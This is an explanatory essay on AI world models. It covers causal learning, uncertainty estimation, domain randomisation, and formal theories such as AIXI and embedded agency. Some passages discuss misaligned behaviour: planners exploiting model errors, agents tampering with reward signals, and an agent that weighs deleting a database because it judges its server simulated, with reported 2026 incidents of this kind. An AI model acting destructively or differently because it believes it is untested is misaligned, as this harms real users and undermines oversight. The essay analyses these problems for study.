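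Visual training doesn't guarantee human-like visual ratings. The original GPT-4o-mini can process images, yet its visual ratings had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, much worse than those of GPT-4 in the earlier study. Differences in the instructions or the scoring may explain some of this.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) found a similar split between what models contain and what they express. In the study, 21 models named properties of abstract concepts, a task on which people tend to mention bodily, social and emotional experiences. The models' answers differed greatly and consistently from people's, although earlier work cited in the paper found that models can approximate people's emotional and sensorimotor ratings. Google's Gemma models had internal features related to the same kinds of experience, so at least some of the structure was there even though it did not shape their answers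 as it does people's.

### More input, the ability to act, and feedback

People who say that AI needs to learn from more than text may have different remedies in mind. In ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), Fei-Fei Li describes world models as learning "the statistical structure of space and time", which a system could in principle do by watching. Yann LeCun wants an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions". It could learn this from recordings only if they also showed what the actions were.

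It helps to separate three things that engineers might add to a language model:

CLIP, a model from OpenAI, takes in both images and text, but it was trained only to match images with their captions. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that CLIP's representations don't refer to anything, because its training never rewarded it for representing the world accurately.

**The ability to act.** In SayCan, a 2022 robotics project, a language model turned requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps, and a robot carried them out. The engineers did not train the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so it could act through the robot's body but did not learn from the results.

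**Feedback from the agent's own actions.** Hill and colleagues (2020) trained an agent in a simulated room. When it approached an unfamiliar object, it received the object's name, as in "This is a dax". Later it had to pick up a dax, and training rewarded it for choosing the right object, so its own success or failure determined what it learned about the word. Coelho Mollo and Millière count this as a clear case of reference, although the daxes were virtual.

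Few comparisons change only one kind of experience at a time. GPT-4's images and the human video in GR00T 2's training were extra input, so they don't show what either model would have gained from acting. V-JEPA 2 did learn from actions, but they came from recordings of people operating robots. A clean test would start with four copies of one model and give the first more text, the second video, the third the same video with a record of the actions, and the fourth a robot to control. All four would then answer the same questions about language, space and physics. They would also need to receive the same amount of information, or an apparent benefit from acting might only come from having more data.

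For *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963), the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, except for a few hours a day in a small carousel. One kitten walked, which turned the carousel and carried a second kitten round in a gondola on the other side. Both saw much the same striped walls, but only the walking kitten could change its view by moving.

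Afterwards, the kittens that had walked behaved normally. They stretched out their paws when somebody lowered them towards a surface, and they avoided a steep drop. The kittens from the gondola generally did neither, although they recovered after a couple of days of moving around freely in the light. So seeing alone does not teach a kitten to guide its movements by sight.

It is less clear why the two kittens differed. The gondola kitten had no control over the carousel, but it also had no signal of the movements that were changing its view. If the passive learner were a machine, engineers could give it that signal without giving it control. They could record the walking kitten's motor commands and supply them with the pictures, which is roughly what V-JEPA 2's predictor received from the robot recordings. The gondola kitten may also have learned that its leg movements didn't affect what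 it saw, which was true only in the gondola.

### Why intervention reveals what observation can't

There is a more general reason to think that actions matter. Suppose the software agent has checked a web service at many random moments, and found the following:

| | Responses slow | Responses fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory use high** | 40% | 10% |
| **Memory use low** | 10% | 40% |

High memory use and slow responses usually go together. A lack of free memory may slow the service down, or the service may slow down first, causing requests to pile up in memory while they wait. Either way, the service is slow 80% of the time when memory use is high, and memory use is high 80% of the time when the service is slow. Both explanations fit the table exactly, so even a million more observations wouldn't help to choose between them.

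An intervention can. The agent starts a program on a test server that fills up the memory, at moments chosen by chance. Researchers write this as do(memory high), to distinguish it from merely finding the memory full. If the memory is the cause, then

P(slow | do(memory high)) = 0.8

If slowness is the cause, filling the memory makes no difference, and the service is slow as often as it was overall:

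P(slow | do(memory high)) = 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5

If the result were 0.5, it would also be possible that heavy traffic causes both. The agent could test this by deliberately slowing the responses and seeing whether memory use rises.

If the agent filled the memory only when the service was already slow, full memory and slow service would again occur together because of the agent's timing, even if filling the memory did not slow the service. Recordings of skilled robot operators have the same defect, because the operators' actions depend on what they see.

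The agent doesn't have to intervene itself, however. An engineer might have run the same test last year and written, "We filled the memory at random and responses slowed down." A language model that reads this sentence can learn the causal direction without running the test. Text contains many such reports, from recipes to clinical trials. Learning from text is therefore a poor example of pure observation, because the text the model observes often records the results of other people's interventions.

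### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent can't cope with enough changes to its environment unless it has learned what causes what. A causal model, in their sense, consists of a graph with arrows from causes to effects, and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. The theorem applies under these conditions:

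- The agent makes one decision, which doesn't change any of the variables that its success depends on. Predicting or classifying something is an example.
- The best decision depends on the environment's probabilities, so no single answer is always right.
- Somebody can change any variable by a rule that ignores the others, such as fixing its value or adding a constant, or can choose at random between several such changes. The agent learns which change is in force, but gets no chance to practise under it.
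- Under every such change, the agent's expected score is at most δ below the best possible. This shortfall is its regret.

If δ is zero, an observer who sees only the agent's decisions can reconstruct the causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable that influences the agent's score. If δ is small, the observer gets an approximation whose errors grow in proportion to δ, and may miss some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find decisions with low regret.

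The proof relies on finding the probability at which an agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent bets on whether the web service will be slow or fast, and wins a point if it is right. The observer announces that somebody will fill the memory with probability p and will otherwise force the responses to be fast. If full memory makes responses slow 80% of the time, the chance of a slow response is 0.8p. This passes 50% when p is 0.625, so a perfect agent switches its bet from "fast" to "slow" at that value. If memory has no effect and responses are slow half the time anyway, the chance is 0.5p, which never exceeds 50%, so the agent never has a reason to bet on "slow". The observer can therefore infer what the agent has learned about the effect of filling the memory from the value of p at which it switches.

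Exceptions require a coincidence. For example, changing a variable might alter how much the outcome varies but not its average. If only the average affects the best decision, the agent's choices contain no information about that variable. Richens and Everitt also tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, and compared its errors for agents with different amounts of regret.

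The theorem assumes an agent that copes with every possible change to every variable, and no real system does. An agent that copes with fewer changes probably still has some causal knowledge, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it has a complete model. The theorem also excludes agents whose decisions affect their surroundings, such as the robot and the software agent. Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to such agents, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up in which, according to its title, the result holds "even under mediation", meaning when the decision works through the environment. The later theorem by Richens and colleagues, about agents with many goals, covers actions that change the state.

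The theorem holds regardless of how the agent learned. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a particular treatment. The doctor can't make random decisions there to see what happens, so he or she must already know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. Much of that knowledge could come from books, because books report what happened when other people intervened.

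But the training data must contain enough information to determine the causal structure. A table like the one for memory and slowness doesn't, unless the agent makes further assumptions, and training a bigger network on the same table wouldn't help. This limits what can be learned from recordings, whether text, video or sensor readings.

An agent that can act has two advantages over one that learns only from text, even a very large amount of it. It can choose the test that would answer its current question, as the four-legged robot did when it picked the movement for which its candidate body models gave the most different predictions. It can also learn facts that nobody has written down. For example, it could learn from books how elbow joints wear out, but discover by moving its own arm that the elbow stops two degrees short.

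## How world models represent uncertainty about states and outcomes

To choose the test that would answer its question, an agent needs some representation of what it doesn't know. A robot about to push a mug along a counter can be uncertain about:

- the present state, such as whether the mug is full
- the outcome, because the same push may slide the same mug 8 cm one time and 12 cm the next
- the dynamics, because the robot's model may be wrong about how mugs slide, for instance on a wet counter

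Researchers call uncertainty from randomness aleatoric and uncertainty from a lack of knowledge epistemic. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but it doesn't make a push less random. Doubts about the mug's contents and about the dynamics are epistemic. One look into the mug may show whether it is full, while correcting the dynamics takes more training, such as practice on wet counters.

### Why a single model can be confidently wrong

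A stochastic latent like Dreamer's can represent uncertainty about both the state and the outcome. It can assign probabilities to a mug being full or empty, and repeated draws from its predictions give a range of distances the mug might slide. But every draw uses the same network weights and therefore the same learned dynamics. If the network treats wet counters like dry ones, a thousand draws for a wet counter will all show the mug stopping after about 10 cm. The network is trained to give accurate probabilities only on its training recordings. Given an input unlike any of them, it still outputs a distribution, but nothing in its training has made that distribution wide.

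In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) measured how much sampling more predictions improves decisions. In one simulated task, a robot pushed a block across a tabletop towards a target, and a video model predicted the result of each possible push. They scored decisions by regret, where 0 is the best available action and 1 is the average for a random one. In the training recordings, the robot nearly always made a default push. When 5% of the recordings showed other pushes, averaging 16 predicted videos per action instead of using one lowered regret from 0.17 to 0.12. When only 0.5% showed other pushes, regret stayed above 0.68. Averaging more predictions reduces random noise but does not remove an error that all the predictions share.

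Samples from a world model can help engineers find rare accidents that the model allows for. *StressDream* (2026) searches the random noise from which a video model generates futures to find outcomes that are both plausible and serious. In tests with access to the true dynamics, it steered the model towards failures only when those failures were plausible. An accident that the model wrongly rules out would be much harder to find this way.

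### Ensembles

A common way to estimate uncertainty about the dynamics is to train several models, called an ensemble, on the same task, each from different random starting weights and often on a different sample of the data. The models should agree where the data determine the answer, so disagreement between them suggests that the data leave it uncertain.

If model i predicts an average of μᵢ with a variance of σᵢ², and μ̄ is the average of all N predictions, then

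total variance = (1/N) Σ σᵢ² + (1/N) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

The mean of the predicted variances estimates the aleatoric part, and the variance of the predicted means estimates the epistemic part. Suppose five models predict how many centimetres the mug will slide:

| Counter | Predicted means | Variance in each prediction | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 10.0, 10.1, 9.9, 10.0, 10.0 | 4 | 4 | 0.004 |
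| Wet | 4, 7, 10, 13, 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 18 |

The average prediction is 10 cm on both counters. On the dry one, the models all predict that the slide varies from push to push, with a standard deviation of 2 cm. On the wet one, each model gives an uncertainty of only about half a centimetre, but their predictions are 3 cm apart, so at least four of them must be badly wrong. A robot with only one of these models would have no sign that its prediction might be wrong.

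The difference also matters for yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose ten models predict whether a restart will bring back a web service. All ten might give it a 70% chance, or seven might give it 100% and three 0%. The average is 70% and the total variance is 0.21 in both cases. If the restart fails, an agent whose models all gave 70% has reason to try again, while an agent whose models disagreed has learned that the three that predicted failure were right and should look for another repair.

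Agreement among networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because five networks with the same design, trained on the same recordings, can make the same mistake. The formula would then give almost no epistemic uncertainty. Disagreement among the four-legged robot's candidate body models was also only a rough guide to their error.

### Planning over sampled outcomes

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, used an ensemble for planning. Their method is called PETS, short for probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling. As *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) describes it, each network in the ensemble outputs a distribution over the next state. The planner uses model-predictive control, as V-JEPA 2 does, but scores each sequence of actions as follows:

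1. It creates a set of particles, which are imagined copies of the current state.
2. It moves each particle forward one action at a time, drawing every new state from a network's predicted distribution.
3. It scores the sequence by the particles' predicted rewards.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a later method built on PETS in which each particle keeps the same network for the whole rollout. This matters because a wrong model is usually wrong in the same direction every time. Suppose the robot makes ten pushes on the wet counter. If each particle keeps its network, disagreement between the networks alone gives the total distance a standard deviation of about 42 cm. If the particles switched networks at random before every push, the errors would partly cancel and the standard deviation would be only about 13 cm, making the plan look far safer than it is.

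On several benchmarks, PETS matched the final performance of methods that learn without a dynamics model, and it needed much less training data. On half-cheetah, where a simulated two-legged body learns to run, it used 8 times fewer samples than one such method, Soft Actor-Critic, and 125 times fewer than another, Proximal Policy Optimization. But a planner that only averages the particles' rewards isn't cautious, because it can still choose an action sequence that the networks disagree about if the average reward is high enough.

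### Seeking disagreement in order to learn

A robot that is free to explore can use disagreement among predictions to choose what to try. Plan2Explore, the agent in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020), trains an ensemble alongside its world model. Each member predicts the next latent state, and the agent's reward during exploration is the variance among the predictions. The agent uses imagined rollouts to find actions that should lead to disagreement, so it can seek out situations it has not yet encountered.

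A simpler method rewards the agent for prediction errors, so a robot using it might spend all day watching leaves move outside the kitchen window, because their motion never becomes predictable. Plan2Explore instead rewards disagreement among the ensemble's members. Given enough examples, the members all predict the same average motion for the leaves, and their disagreement falls to zero even though the motion is still random.

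The method did well across 20 control tasks in which the agent explored from images without any task reward. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) applies the same idea to a robot, whose world model supplies a curiosity signal that guides it towards experiences that will improve its vision.

Kim and colleagues found that collecting data where a model is most uncertain can also work badly. Their starting model, trained on recordings where only 0.5% of pushes departed from the default, had a regret of 0.73. They then compared ways of choosing 300 new recordings. Regret fell to about 0.30 when they recorded the pushes missing from the data, 0.31 when they spread the recordings evenly over all pushes, and 0.38 when they recorded where the model was most uncertain. Collecting more data in the original way also gave 0.38.

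Their explanation is that a generative model may be confident where it has no data, so its uncertainty is a poor guide to where data is missing. This doesn't refute Plan2Explore, which keeps updating its ensemble as it explores. Kim and colleagues instead compared ways of allocating a fixed budget to single decisions. But their explanation is a good reason to count what the recordings contain when possible. Counting is easy for a short list of pushes but much harder for a robot with dozens of joints.

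### When a planner exploits the model's errors

Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller inside a world model's simulation, where it learned to make fireballs vanish, a tactic that worked only because the model was wrong. Any planner that searches hard enough will exploit its model's errors to some degree. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that are equally good in reality, and the model's estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the plan with the highest estimate will look about 2.5 points better than it is. Comparing more plans increases this overestimate because the largest error tends to be larger.

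One remedy is to keep imagined rollouts short, and Wang and colleagues cite MBPO as a method that does this. An agent that trains on three-step rollouts can't exploit an error that takes 20 steps to build up, but it needs another way to learn about consequences 20 steps away.

MOPO, a method for agents that must learn from fixed recordings, penalises uncertainty instead. If r̂ is the predicted reward for an action and u is a measure of the model's uncertainty, the agent trains on

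r̂ − λu

where λ sets how cautious it is. Suppose a push on the dry counter has a predicted reward of 10 and a push on the wet counter 12, and u is the standard deviation of the five predicted means, which is 0.06 on the dry counter and 4.2 on the wet one. With λ = 1, the scores are about 9.9 and 7.8, so the robot chooses the dry counter. With λ = 0.1, they are about 10.0 and 11.6, and it chooses the wet one. A related method, MOReL, ends an imagined rollout when the uncertainty crosses a threshold.

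MOPO penalises the uncertainty that Plan2Explore seeks out. Both approaches make sense because a Plan2Explore agent can try the wet counter and find out which model was right, while a MOPO agent is limited to old recordings and can't test the models' predictions.

Penalizing uncertainty can lead to worse choices when the model is already good. Across four sets of tasks, Kim and colleagues tried lowering each action's score by a multiple of the spread in the predictions. When 25% of the recordings departed from the default action, this gave a regret of 0.146, slightly worse than the 0.126 from using the model without a penalty.

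Their own method, CURE, relies on how well the recordings cover the planner's choices, which they call support. It compares the planner with each alternative action b:

certificate = predicted gain over b − (model error × difference in support)

CURE estimates the model error on recordings held out of training. It measures support by dividing how often the planner takes an action in a given scene by how often that action appears in the recordings of that scene. If the planner always takes an action that appears in one recording out of a thousand, this ratio is 1,000, and even a small model error can cancel a large predicted gain. If the certificate is too low, CURE collects new recordings where they are missing.

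In the block-pushing simulation, 22% of decisions passed the test. Their average regret was 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Choosing the same share of decisions by the visual quality of the predicted videos gave an average regret of 0.49, higher than that of the decisions left out. CURE also did slightly better than an ensemble of ten models that scored actions by a lower bound. With very few unusual actions in the recordings, CURE's regret was 0.385 and the ensemble's was 0.428. The planner chose one action for the whole video in these tests, so they don't show how well the certificate would work for a long task in which every action changes what the robot faces next.

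### Calibrated confidence in generated video

Training ten copies of a video model with billions of parameters is usually too expensive, so several recent methods try to estimate confidence from a single model. To be useful as a probability, the confidence has to be calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

Researchers test whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy by sorting its predictions into bins by confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, and the maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin. If 100 predictions with 90% confidence are right 80 times, and 100 with 60% confidence are right 60 times, the ECE is 0.05 and the MCE is 0.10.

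In *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied this test to a video model for robots. Their method, C3, adds a small network that takes the video model's internal features as input. For each small part of a generated frame's compressed representation, the network outputs the probability that the error is below a chosen threshold.

They trained it with scoring rules that reward confidence for matching how often the model is right. One is the Brier score, (q − y)², where q is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the part is accurate and 0 if it isn't. If a part is accurate 70% of the time, a confidence of 0.7 gives the lowest average penalty, 0.21, while a confidence of 1 gives 0.30.

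On test recordings from the DROID robot video collection, C3 had an ECE of 0.073 and an MCE of 0.174. Its heat maps also showed high uncertainty at visible mistakes, such as a nonexistent green object that the model generated in the gripper in one video.

To test the model on unfamiliar scenes, Mei and colleagues recorded 50 movements of a real arm in a toy kitchen. They added strange background objects, changed the lighting, cluttered the scene, introduced new things to grasp, or attached items such as a towel to the gripper. They report only a very small drop in calibration. The paper gives an ECE of 0.0998 and an MCE of 0.171, but doesn't make clear whether these figures are for the unfamiliar scenes.

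This is encouraging, but a well-calibrated network can still fail to identify its errors. If 70% of all parts are accurate, a network that always outputs 70% is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the inaccurate ones. C3 does better than that, but on DROID the correlation between its confidence and the actual error was only −0.149. The guarantee from the scoring rules applies only to scenes like those in the training data. C3's network learned from recordings, as the video model did, so it can be wrong about a new kitchen for the same reasons. C3 also doesn't distinguish a random outcome from a lack of knowledge, since its confidence is low in both cases.

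S-QUBED, a method for text-to-video models, does try to separate them. Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar (2025), in *How Confident are Video Models?*, have a language model rewrite a vague prompt, such as "a cat doing something", in ten more specific ways. The video model then generates ten videos for each version. They treat the spread among the rewritten prompts as aleatoric and the spread among the videos for one prompt as epistemic. (Strictly, the two add up to the uncertainty about the prompt and video together, not about the video alone.)

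Because a generated video is rarely just right or wrong, researchers tested calibration by checking whether higher uncertainty went with less similarity to the real video. They found this relationship at the 99% confidence level on one dataset, but the evidence was weaker on another, at 89.9%.

S-QUBED's use of "epistemic" is doubtful, though. A model that knew everything about coins would still produce both heads and tails for a detailed prompt about a coin toss, and S-QUBED would count that variation as a lack of knowledge. The method could also miss a real lack of knowledge. In the paper's opening example, a model asked for a video of "Jeff Einstein" shows Albert Einstein. If it did so every time, the videos would vary little and the measured uncertainty would be low.

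A world model's predictions can also be checked without calculating a probability. In *SC3-Eval*, Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026) use a video model to predict how well robot controllers will clear a table. After generating a short stretch of video, the same model infers the robot's actions from it, and the system compares them with the controller's commands. If they differ too much, the system stops the rollout.

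Across seven controllers, the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.929 with this rule and 0.871 without it. Tseng and colleagues describe the signal as an indicator of reliability, not a calibrated probability of error. It also misses some kinds of error. If the arm moves exactly as commanded while the mug passes through a shelf, the inferred actions may still match the commands.

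### Domain randomisation

Engineers who train a kitchen robot in a physics simulator rarely know every property of the real kitchen. With domain randomisation, they train it across many simulators with different settings, such as counter friction, mug weight, lighting and motor delay. They hope the real kitchen falls within the range of these settings.

A controller trained with domain randomisation can't rely on one exact value of friction. It may learn movements that work for all the values used in training. If it has a memory, it may also learn to estimate the friction from how the mug first slides and adjust the next push. Uncertainty about the dynamics then becomes uncertainty about the state, because friction is one more hidden quantity to infer. The robot doesn't need to represent whether its kitchen is real, because it can treat a real counter as another friction setting.

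This works less well when the real value is outside the training range. A mug that starts at speed v slides a distance of v²/(2μg), where μ is the friction coefficient and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If μ ranges from 0.2 to 0.6 in the training simulators, a mug that starts at half a metre per second slides between 2 and 6 cm in all of them. On a wet counter with a coefficient of 0.05, it slides about 25 cm and may go over the edge. An ensemble trained on the same simulators might not give any warning, since none of its members was trained on friction that low.

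Engineers can widen the range, but if the robot can't tell in advance how slippery a counter is, it has to push at half the speed everywhere to keep the slide under 6 cm at a friction of 0.05. Engineers also need a range for every property that matters. If there are 20 properties, and each range independently has a 95% chance of including the true value, the chance that all of them do is 36%. No friction setting helps with something the simulator leaves out, such as a sticky patch of spilled juice.

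The robot may also fail to detect the problem. Suppose it uses the belief formula to estimate friction, and assumes its measurements of the slide are off by about 1 cm. A slide of 25 cm is 19 standard deviations from the nearest prediction, so it is almost impossible under every friction setting. But the final division makes the probabilities add up to 1, and nearly all of that probability goes to a friction of 0.2. The robot can detect the problem by checking the sum before the division, which is the probability of the measurement under its whole set of models. If that sum is tiny, the robot should treat the whole range of settings as suspect and slow down, instead of picking the best setting within it.

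## Formal models of doubt about the external world

A robot trained with domain randomisation doesn't have to represent whether its kitchen is real. In theory, an agent could represent no kitchen at all, only the stream of numbers from its camera. The best-known mathematical model of an ideal learner works this way, which makes it useful for studying what an agent needs before it can doubt its surroundings.

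### Predicting inputs without a world

Solomonoff induction, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, predicts a sequence by considering every computer program that could have produced it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the weight of a sequence x, up to a constant factor, as

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so shorter explanations count for more. Suppose only three programs fit the data so far, with lengths of 10, 12 and 13 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 8:2:1. If the shortest program outputs 1 next and the others output 0, the probability of a 1 is 8/11, or about 73%.

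*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes this as a universal but incomputable solution to passive prediction problems. Nobody can calculate M exactly, because no general method can determine whether a program will eventually output x or run forever without doing so.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains that the method's total loss is guaranteed to exceed that of any program in the mixture by at most a fixed amount, which depends on the program's starting weight. For a 1,000-bit program, the amount is about 1,000 bits, the loss from guessing 1,000 coin flips. The guarantee covers only predictions, so the program that predicts best doesn't have to describe anything physical.

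AIXI adds actions and rewards. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, built it by combining Solomonoff induction with the theory of optimal decisions. At step k, with m steps in total, AIXI chooses

aₖ = argmax Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · W

Here W is the combined weight, Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), of all programs q that would output the observations and rewards o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ if given the actions a₁ … aₘ. The formula multiplies each possible future's total reward by its weight. Each sum runs over the inputs that might come next, and each "max" picks the best action at that point.

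Some of these programs may compute a whole kitchen, locate the robot's camera in it and output the pixels. But AIXI doesn't require this, since it weights programs only by their length and output. Suppose a second program, 30 bits longer, computes a data centre where a simulator renders exactly the same pixels. It gets about a billionth of the first program's weight, and no observation will change that ratio. The weight AIXI gives to the kitchen being real would then depend on program length and make no difference to its predictions.

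AIXI's models of the world also leave out AIXI itself. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons from outside. Every program in the mixture receives actions up to step m, so none describes a world in which something interferes with the process that chooses them. If the robot's computer stands on the kitchen counter, AIXI could learn that spilling juice on it turns the picture black, but it could not represent that the juice had also ended its calculations. AIXI is also uncomputable, so no program it considers could contain an exact copy of it.

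### Linking a physical description to the inputs

An agent can doubt that its pixels come from a kitchen only if it has some representation of their source. In *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, Bensinger (2013) calls such a representation a bridge hypothesis, a belief that links a physical description of the world to the agent's own inputs.

His example is an imaginary agent called Cai, which receives a sequence of colours. In Cai's model, the world is a grid of nine tiles, and Cai is the black tile in the middle. Each group of four colours shows the tiles to the south, west, north and east. Two hypotheses explain the colours so far:

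| | Bridge | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | Black tiles look cyan, white ones yellow and grey ones magenta | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, but some arrangements turn white tiles black or black tiles white |
| **B** | The same, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, and nothing else changes |

Hypothesis A has a simpler bridge and hypothesis B has simpler physics, and the two predict different future colours. A robot faces the same choice when a mug looks blue only in the left half of its camera image. The light may be different on that side of the kitchen, or the lens may have a tinted patch.

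The agent has to limit the complexity of both parts. Bensinger points out that with no limit on the bridge, the universe could consist of a single apricot, with each atom linked separately to some complex experience. If the bridge has to be extremely simple, the agent will conclude that the world is made of objects shaped like its own inputs.

Bensinger wants the agent to treat the bridge hypothesis as uncertain and update it like any other belief, rather than have engineers set it in advance. Engineers aren't certain how the agent's inputs arise from physics, and someone may later replace the camera. In his follow-up, *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger concedes that a permanent line between physical and bridge hypotheses is also risky, because the designer may penalise complexity too heavily for one of the two kinds.

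Cai's grid is also far too small to contain Cai's own computations. Either those computations take place outside the grid, as if Cai were plugged into a simulation, or the world is more complicated than Cai's model. AIXI can't consider this question about itself.

### Agents that are part of the world they model

Demski and Garrabrant call agents like AIXI dualistic and contrast them with embedded agents, which are part of their environment. An embedded agent is smaller than its environment, is made of the same kind of material, can reason about and change itself, and has no clear boundary that its inputs and outputs cross.

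Each of these is a problem for the belief formula. The formula assumes that the true world is among the possibilities, but an agent smaller than the world can't store even one complete description of it. When that assumption fails, the agent's probabilities may swing back and forth forever or be badly calibrated, and it may get hidden causes wrong even while predicting its inputs well. Good predictions therefore give little assurance that the agent is right about a question like "real or simulated", which is entirely about a hidden cause.

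Self-knowledge causes another problem. If the agent's model assigns probability 0 to the agent taking action A, then the probability of any result B given A is 0/0, which is undefined, so the agent can't work out what would have happened if it had taken A.

*Embedded Agency* surveys such problems and covers partial solutions, including the reflective oracle. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the device. It answers at random where a definite answer would create a contradiction. Agents with access to it can model each other as ordinary parts of the world, but they still need unlimited computing power.

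Wyeth and Hutter tried a more direct fix, called joint AIXI, which predicts its own actions along with its inputs instead of treating them as coming from outside. They tested it on a very simple environment, where the reward always equals the last action, 0 or 1, and proved that there is a sequence of actions after which joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident of this rule. Rescaling its probabilities so that they add up to 1 removes the problem for environments without randomness. The bad sequence is a worst case, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever produce it.

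Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) departs further from AIXI. She objects that an agent like AIXI gives its own viewpoint a special place in physics. "The camera goes black" is very short to describe in pixels, so a program in which gravity changes whenever that happens is only slightly longer than one with ordinary gravity. The agent would therefore take seriously the idea that throwing a towel over its camera changes the laws of nature.

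A hypothesis in Kosoy's theory is a joint belief about physics and about what every program would output, since a limited agent can be uncertain about both. The agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of the single one a Bayesian would use, and chooses actions by their worst case across the set. An operation called the bridge transform works out which programs the physical universe is running. The agent locates itself by finding where the universe runs the agent's own source code, and on which inputs, so it doesn't need a separate bridge hypothesis.

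Kosoy also worries that an agent that favours short programs might become nearly certain that it is in a simulation. Picking out one robot's camera from a physical universe may take a long description, whereas a simulator built to feed an agent its observations could make them easy to find. Whoever the agent imagines running the simulation could then influence what it does. This is speculative, but it shows that preferring simple explanations doesn't automatically lead an agent to believe that its kitchen is real.

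Kosoy's theory requires that running more computations never makes a universe worse, so an empty universe is always the worst outcome. She acknowledges that this seems to contradict human preferences, since people can easily imagine fates worse than nonexistence.

### When the world model changes under a goal

If an agent replaces its world model, its goal may no longer make sense. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states that a model contains. His example is an agent meant to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects.

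AIXI avoids the problem because its goal is to maximise a reward signal, and it keeps receiving that signal whatever model it uses. De Blanc objects that people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent might tamper with.

He proposes translating the goal instead. If U is the old measure of how good each state is, and φ maps each new state to a probability distribution over old ones, then

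new value of state s = Σ φ(s → s′) · U(s′)

where the sum covers the old states s′. A computer searches for the φ that makes the two models most nearly interchangeable. Translating a state into the other model, predicting the result of an action there and translating back should give about the same answer as predicting it directly.

De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent at first models the corridor as four squares and aims to stand on the rightmost one, then discovers that there are five. The best of ten searches matched the ends of the corridor to each other and split the new middle square about equally between the two old middle ones. The agent's new goal was therefore to stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. If its goal had been to stand on the old third square, the new middle square would have been worth about 0.5 and the square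 to its right 1.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it's too slow for large models. It also handles simulations awkwardly, because φ depends only on how the states behave, not on what they are. Suppose a robot whose goal is to put a mug in a cupboard discovers that its kitchen is simulated. If the simulated mug behaves exactly like a real one, the translation will give it full value. Engineers who want the robot to value real and simulated mugs differently would have to put that distinction into its original goal.

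### "Real or simulated" as a hidden variable

None of this machinery is necessary for a simpler version of the question. The software agent that repairs a web service can treat "real or simulated" as one more hidden part of the state, like whether the disk is full. For evidence e, Bayes' rule then gives

P(real | e) / P(simulated | e) = P(real) / P(simulated) × P(e | real) / P(e | simulated)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose 99 out of 100 of the agent's sessions take place on imitation servers, so it starts with P(real) = 0.01. It then finds a customer's angry message about a missing invoice, which is 20 times likelier on a real server. Later it finds an independent piece of evidence that is just as strong:

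| Evidence so far | Odds, real to simulated | P(real) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 : 99 | 0.01 |
| One item | 20 : 99 | 0.17 |
| Two items | 400 : 99 | 0.80 |

After the first item, the agent should still think that the server is probably simulated. After the second, it should think the opposite.

The result depends heavily on the items being independent. If engineers built the test server from a copy of a real customer database, one genuine-looking message makes the next much less surprising. If the second item, given the first, is only twice as likely on a real server as on a test server, P(real) rises to 0.29 instead of 0.80.

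The agent also needs to know how common the evidence is on both real and imitation servers. An account named "Test User" suggests a simulation, but engineers create such accounts on live systems too. If 60% of imitation servers have one and 30% of real ones do, finding one only halves the odds that the server is real. In a perfect simulation, every likelihood ratio is 1, so the agent's probability doesn't change.

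What the agent should do is a separate question. Suppose an action, such as deleting a database to save time, gains 1 point if the server is simulated and costs 100 if it is real. With p for P(real), the action is worth taking only if

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 100 > 0

which means that p must be below 1/101, or about 0.0099. Even the starting value of 0.01 rules the action out, though only just, with an expected loss of 0.01 points. After one item of evidence, the expected loss is about 16 points. An agent can therefore be 99% sure that it is in a simulation, have good reasons for thinking so, and still be wrong to go ahead. In the 2026 incidents in which agents took real systems for simulated ones, a better estimate of P(real) was not the only possible safeguard.

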